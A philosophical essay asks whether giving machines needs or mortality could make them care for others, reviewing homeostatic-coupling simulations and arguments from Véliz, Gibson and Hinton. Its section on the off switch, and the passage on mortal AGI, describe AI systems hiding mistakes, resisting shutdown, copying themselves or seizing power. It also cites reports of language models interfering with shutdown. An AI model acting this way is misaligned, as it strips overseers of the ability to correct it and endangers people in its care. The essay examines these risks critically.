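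Véliz first replies that machines follow proxies for moral reasons rather than the reasons themselves. A programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry, and it would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but there will always be a case nobody thought of. Her second reply, which she considers more important, is that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, we will let the people who built and used them escape blame.

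The first reply is less convincing now than it was in 2021, when Véliz wrote that we can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only programme it differently. People now change what a chatbot does by explaining things to it in ordinary English, and most chatbots can say why a crying child should still have the vaccine. Véliz could answer that the explanation doesn't matter to the chatbot, and that the chatbot may still make mistakes in stranger cases. But people also make mistakes in strange cases, and they too rely on proxies, as the patients who have never felt pain do when they look for a grimace to judge whether someone is in pain.

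Her second reply is good advice, but it doesn't show that the functionalist is mistaken. We can blame a company for a dangerous robot whatever we think about the robot, just as we can blame a hospital for the mistakes of a doctor it should never have hired.

The woman with the sore foot mainly wants the zombie to get off it, so the functionalist seems to be right about restraint, provided that the machine is reliable. Care is harder, because Véliz may be right that a being to which nothing matters has no concern for anyone. But she requires feeling, not mortality, so the immortal Prometheus would meet her condition because he feels the eagle's beak. She also says that sentience isn't sufficient, since psychopaths can feel pain and she doesn't count them as full moral agents. If she is right, being breakable would bring a robot no closer to caring unless it felt something when it broke, and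 even that might not be enough.

### A robot that can break down

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), a group that includes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, make the most detailed proposal for giving machines something to lose. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, they argue that agents that have to maintain themselves could learn to cope with unfamiliar situations and to care for others. They set out a framework for testing this and cite other people's simulations, but report no experiments of their own.

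Their framework uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to prefer those that bring more reward. A learning agent has sensors, a policy (the rule that picks its actions) and actuators, such as wheels or arms. In most simulations the world can't damage any of these. If a program loses a game of chess, it begins the next one with all its abilities intact. Christov-Moore and colleagues want the agent to be part of its world, so that a fall can blur its camera or a shortage of energy can slow its thinking. They borrow Heidegger's terms for these conditions but define them as an engineer would:

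- A terminal state is one that the agent cannot leave, whatever it does. An agent is mortal if there are such states for it to fall into.
- Integrity is the agent's ability to stay out of terminal states, and health is how likely it is to keep doing so over a given time.
- Vulnerability is the extent to which changes in the agent's sensors, actuators or policy make a terminal state more likely.

These definitions are narrower than the ordinary words. A robot that never wore out would count as mortal if a fall could destroy it, because mortality here means that an agent can die, not that it must. Prometheus would not be vulnerable to the eagle, because losing his liver never brings him closer to a terminal state. The definition of vulnerability also leaves out harms that hurt without endangering, such as toothache and humiliation, though much human care responds to such harms.

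The framework also depends on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. Researchers usually define it as

E(*s*) = max I(*A*; *S′*),

where *s* is the present state, *A* is the agent's next action or series of actions, *S′* is the state that results, and I is the information, in bits, that the action carries about the result. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. If every action has a certain result, this is just the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. A robot that can drive to any of eight rooms has an empowerment of 3 bits. If a wheel jams and it can reach only two rooms, it has 1 bit. In a terminal state everything it does leads to the same result, so it has none.

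Christov-Moore and colleagues argue from self-maintenance to care in roughly four steps:

1. An agent that drifts towards a terminal state unless it acts has to keep itself going.
2. Over a long time in an unpredictable world, it does this best by keeping many options open, so it seeks empowerment.
3. Other agents can widen or narrow its options, so it often gains by keeping them in working order.
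4. Since the agent is part of the world, it has no fixed boundary. It may come to treat partners it can predict and coordinate with as part of itself, and so look after them too.

Care is still instrumental at the third step. Suppose two robots on Mars have to lift a solar panel too heavy for either one alone. Each has the same reason to repair the other as it has to oil the winch. Once a stronger robot arrives, the reason to repair the old partner is gone. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that helping others is "instrumentally valuable" at this stage. Like mutual advantage, such care leaves out anyone who will never be useful.

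In the fourth step, which is supposed to go further, they say another's welfare may become part of the agent's own viability. But they make membership of the extended self depend on reliability, coordination and a shared future. The infant in the hut is unreliable, can't coordinate with anyone and reduces the options of whoever picks it up. The winch meets these standards much better. And even if a robot did treat someone as part of itself, it could still sacrifice her to save the rest, as people sometimes agree to lose a gangrenous foot to save the rest of the body. A person wants others to care about her for her own sake, not just as a part of themselves.

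They also hope that such agents would avoid drastic actions after learning from experience that some things can't be undone. This is plausible when the agent would suffer the consequences. But if Anna kills Ben and takes his farm, she may have more options than before, even though she can't undo the killing.

In one simulation, an agent tries to keep as wide a variety of actions and states open to it as possible, but it gives up some of its own freedom so that a pet can move around more. Nobody told it to help. However, it does this when the designers have included the pet's states in the variety it tries to increase, so the pet's freedom is already part of its goal.

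### Two hungry agents

Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested whether agents with needs of their own would help each other. They reported the first results in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and added an experiment on reading another agent's expressions in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). They took the idea from capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh with a monkey that has none.

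In the simplest simulation, one agent, the possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to the other agent, the partner, which can only wait. Each agent is either full or hungry. At each step, a full agent that gets no food has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming hungry, and a hungry agent stays hungry until it eats. The run ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

The possessor learns to reduce a quantity called its drive, which is about 0.05 when it is full and 3 when it is hungry. Keeping a quantity like energy within the limits a system needs is called homeostasis. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor. One had access only to its own state. The second could also observe whether the partner was hungry. In the third, they added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own:

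*D* = *D*(possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(partner).

They call this coupling. The fourth version had both the coupling and the ability to observe.

Suppose the possessor is full and the partner is hungry. If the possessor eats, it stays full. If it passes the food, it has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming hungry, which adds about 0.3 to its drive on average. Without coupling, it gets nothing in exchange for that risk, even if it can see that its partner is starving. With coupling, feeding the partner reduces its own drive by about 1.5, so passing the food is the better choice.

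The possessors learned to behave as this calculation predicts. Yoshida and Man trained each version 20 times, with runs of up to 2,000 steps. The two versions without coupling rarely passed any food, and their runs stayed short. Both versions with coupling passed enough to keep both agents going. The coupled version that couldn't observe its partner passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it, while the one that could observe was more likely to pass food when the partner was hungry.

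Yoshida and Man then made the task harder. In a second simulation, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to a partner stuck at the other end. In a third, both agents moved around a field and could find food for themselves, but either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. The agents again learned to help only when Yoshida and Man had coupled them.

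The field is the most interesting of the three for mutual advantage, because either agent might need rescuing, like crabs that take turns being without a shell. Even so, the uncoupled agents didn't help each other. Helping might still have benefited them, since a learning program can miss a good strategy. But they may have had little to gain from a longer life, because the reward formula rewards reducing drive and has no separate penalty for the end of a run. The agents could go hungry, and a run could end in starvation, but they didn't learn to treat the end itself as a loss, so the simulations are a better test of need than of mortality.

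Previously, the simulation gave the coupled possessor its partner's true state. In the 2025 experiment, the possessor had to infer that state. The same rule converted each agent's energy level into a visible "expression", a list of five numbers. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner's expression. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in the row of squares.

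| Version of the possessor | Trained to read expressions | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observes the partner's expression, no coupling | 356 | 368 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Observes and has coupling | 2,625 | 1,125 |

Being able to read the partner made no difference without coupling. With coupling, even a possessor that read expressions at random kept the partner alive longer, which Yoshida and Man had not expected and can't yet explain. The results varied widely between runs, so the gap between 2,147 and 1,628 may be due to chance.

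Yoshida and Man's experiment is a working model of the idea that an agent's own vulnerability lets it understand what harm is to another. The possessor can interpret its partner's expression because it has been low on energy itself. But this works because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same rule for turning energy into expressions. A robot that learned what distress looks like from its own battery would have no guarantee that a human patient shows distress the same way. Someone would have to teach it what a human grimace means, and they could teach that to a robot that had never run low on anything.

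### How strong does the coupling have to be?

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a much simpler program, which doesn't learn. It works out what would happen after each possible action and picks the one that leaves it in the best predicted internal state. An agent's distress is the amount by which its energy falls short of a set level, and the program acts on

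coupled distress = own distress + λ × partner's distress,

where λ is the strength of the coupling. At λ = 0 the partner's distress counts for nothing, and at λ = 1 it counts as much as the agent's own.

In the first task, the agent has one item of food and an energy level of 0.55, while its partner's level is 0.20. The agent can eat the food, pass it on or do nothing. Sanyal calculated that the agent switches from eating to passing when λ reaches about 0.91, so the partner's distress has to count for nearly as much as the agent's own, even though the partner is much worse off. Without coupling, the agent finishes with 0.79 and the partner with 0.19. With λ at 0.95, the agent finishes 0.25 lower, at 0.54, and the partner 0.25 higher, at 0.44.

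In the second task, the agent has to fetch food from one end of a corridor, carry it past a hazard and hand it over at the other end, all within 18 steps. An uncoupled agent fetched the food and ate it, whether or not it had access to its partner's state. A coupled agent delivered the food at the ninth step. When Sanyal switched off the coupling or fed it false information about the partner's energy, the agent stopped helping, although it could still plan and move as before.

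He also varied the metabolic load, meaning how quickly the agents used up energy and how much the food was worth. Under a low load, the agent helped at every coupling strength he tried from 0.25 to 1. Under a medium or high load, it never rescued its partner, even when the partner's distress counted as much as its own. Coupling gave the agent a motive to help, but it couldn't make the rescue feasible when energy ran down too quickly. The corridor results also show that the figure of 0.91 applies to one situation and isn't a general measure of how much an agent has to care.

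Sanyal doesn't claim that his agent has empathy or moral status. He points out that at λ = 0 nothing in his program lets the partner's state affect the agent's choice, so observation alone was bound to fail. Much the same is true of Yoshida and Man's simulations, where uncoupled agents could learn to help only if they themselves gained by it. Both projects therefore largely confirm that an agent built to look after itself will do so.

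This result is still useful because it tests the hope that agents with needs would come to care about others by looking after themselves. All the agents in these simulations could run low on energy, but that vulnerability wasn't enough to make them help. They helped only when their designers had also made the partner's need matter to the agent.

### Did their own needs contribute anything?

Neither project tested whether the helper needs to be vulnerable, but the formulas suggest that it doesn't. If we delete the possessor's own drive from the first simulation and keep half of its partner's, the possessor will pass food whenever the partner is hungry, without weighing this against its own risk of hunger. An agent that used no energy would also have avoided some of the losses that Sanyal's agent faced in the corridor. In these models, the helper's own needs make helping a sacrifice, which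 gives it a reason not to help.

Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that an agent without needs would only be following an instruction, whereas a coupled agent acts on its own distress. Sanyal similarly says that he did not reward his agent for the partner's welfare, and that the partner's distress affects the agent only by disturbing its internal balance.

Sanyal's agent has a drawback as a model of care, because it helps in order to lower its own predicted distress. If it could switch off the coupling, that would also lower its distress, and it could then eat the food itself. People do something similar when they cross the road to avoid a beggar. Someone who cares about the beggar wants him to have a meal, and would not be satisfied by a pill that made her stop minding his hunger. Seneca's sage, who rescues the sailor without being upset, comes closer to this kind of care than an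 agent that acts to lower its own distress.

An engineer could build an agent whose goal is for the partner to have enough to eat, and it would therefore reject the pill. But that would build in concern for the partner directly, so it would no longer matter whether the agent itself could go hungry.

### The off switch

A machine that has something to lose also has a motive to protect it. Suppose a care robot has been giving an elderly man the wrong dose of his medicine, and a technician comes to switch it off. If the robot's designers have taught it to avoid terminal states, and it can't count on anyone to switch it on again, it has a reason to hide the mistake, lock the door or copy itself to another machine.

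Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction because they share our priorities.

Their reply has some support. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI with almost any goal would try to protect itself, because it can't achieve the goal if it no longer exists. A robot whose only goal is to deliver medicine has a reason to keep running until it has done so. In tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down or replace them, although they have no bodies to maintain. Researchers disagree about whether the models were protecting themselves, trying to finish a task or imitating stories about AI. In any case, building a machine without hunger or mortality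 doesn't guarantee that it will let people switch it off.

But it doesn't follow that we should add another motive for resistance. A robot that wants to keep going only for its patient's sake has no reason to resist being replaced by a better one, but a robot that wants to keep going for its own sake does. Sharing people's predicament also doesn't guarantee sharing their priorities. Hobbes's farmers attack each other because they are all afraid of death.

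Vulnerability could also make a machine safer in another way, because people can deter only an agent that has something to lose. Véliz says that locking up a robot that values nothing would not punish it. A robot that valued its existence would have the same reason for restraint that Anna has while Ben can retaliate. But an agent that seeks empowerment would try to put itself out of people's reach, and Christov-Moore and colleagues say that greater empowerment can reduce vulnerability. Their agent would therefore have less in common with the people whose situation it was meant to share as it got better at looking after itself.

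### Would it be wrong to make a machine mortal?

In *Synthesizing Methuselah*, Gibson (2023) imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is conscious and matters morally as much as a human being. It could run indefinitely if someone kept replacing its hardware, though an accident or a power cut could still end it. Its designers could also program it to shut down permanently after a certain time. They might be tempted to do so because people would otherwise owe it electricity and repairs for as long as it lasted.

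Gibson argues that this would harm the AGI. He compares it to altering an embryo's genes so that a person lives for 40 years instead of 80. One objection, based on what philosophers call the non-identity problem, is that the AGI has no complaint because a different AGI would have existed without the instruction. Gibson replies that adding an instruction to a finished program would probably change one of the AGI's traits, as altering an embryo does, rather than replace it with another AGI.

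Gibson then asks whether mortality might be good for the AGI. Death gives people who procrastinate a helpful deadline, but an AGI could be built not to procrastinate. It might get bored, but it could invent new worlds to explore, delete some of its memories or, as a last resort, choose to end its existence. Gibson concludes that neither procrastination nor boredom would justify imposing death on it.

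The best argument for giving an AGI a limited lifespan is that death has rescued people from many tyrants, and an ageless AGI that seized power might never give it up. Gibson admits that prudence favours mortality for this reason, even though a clever AGI might remove the instruction to die or copy itself before its time ran out. He still concludes that prudence doesn't justify the harm, because the AGI would be dying for our benefit and not its own.

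He overstates one point when he says that making an AGI mortal is worse than shortening a human life because it puts a limit on something limitless. He also accepts that nothing made of matter can last forever, so the AGI would lose years, perhaps a great many, rather than eternity. His conclusion still seems right, at least for an AGI that has done nothing wrong. If the danger is that it might hold power for too long, people can limit its power without shortening its life, as many countries do with presidents through term limits.

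Gibson's objection doesn't apply directly to Christov-Moore and colleagues, because the mortality they want to give agents is the ability to die, which Gibson's ageless AGI already has. But a similar objection applies. If their agents felt nothing when they ran short of energy, making them vulnerable would wrong nobody, though on Véliz's view it wouldn't enable them to care either. If the agents did feel it, then to make them more useful, engineers would be creating beings that could starve, and would owe them more as the project became more successful.

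### Maternal instincts

In August 2025, at a conference in Las Vegas, Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, instead suggested building something like maternal instincts into AI. He expects AI systems to become more intelligent than people and, like Omohundro, thinks they will try to stay in existence whatever their goals are. He thinks they will also try to gain more control, so he doubted that people could keep them submissive. He based his suggestion on the only case he knew of in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it, that of a mother with her baby.

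Hinton's proposal depends on the baby's helplessness and the mother's disposition to respond, not on the machine's own mortality. The immortal mother who went to her son's school play had the instinct Hinton wants. Jonas also took the parent as his model and derived the duty from the child's need. Maternal care evolved in animals that die, which may explain how mothers came to have it, but an engineer who managed to copy the instinct would not have to recreate the conditions in which it evolved.

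A mother's own needs can interfere with her care for her young. A hungry hamster sometimes eats some of her pups. A machine that was never hungry would not face that conflict, although it might face others, for example if its owners wanted it to make money from the people in its care.

Hinton said that he didn't know how to build such an instinct, and the simulations don't solve that problem. A designer can add half of a partner's hunger to an agent's own when hunger is a single number, but nobody has a number for how well a person's life is going. A powerful system that pursued a poor substitute for such a number could do a great deal of harm while appearing devoted.

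The other difficulty is that most people are adults, not babies. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A good mother gradually stops making decisions for her child as the child learns to make them. Machines that stayed far more capable than people might never judge them ready to decide for themselves. An instinct to protect would have to include a willingness to let adults take risks and make mistakes, as a mother does when her grown son rides a motorcycle.
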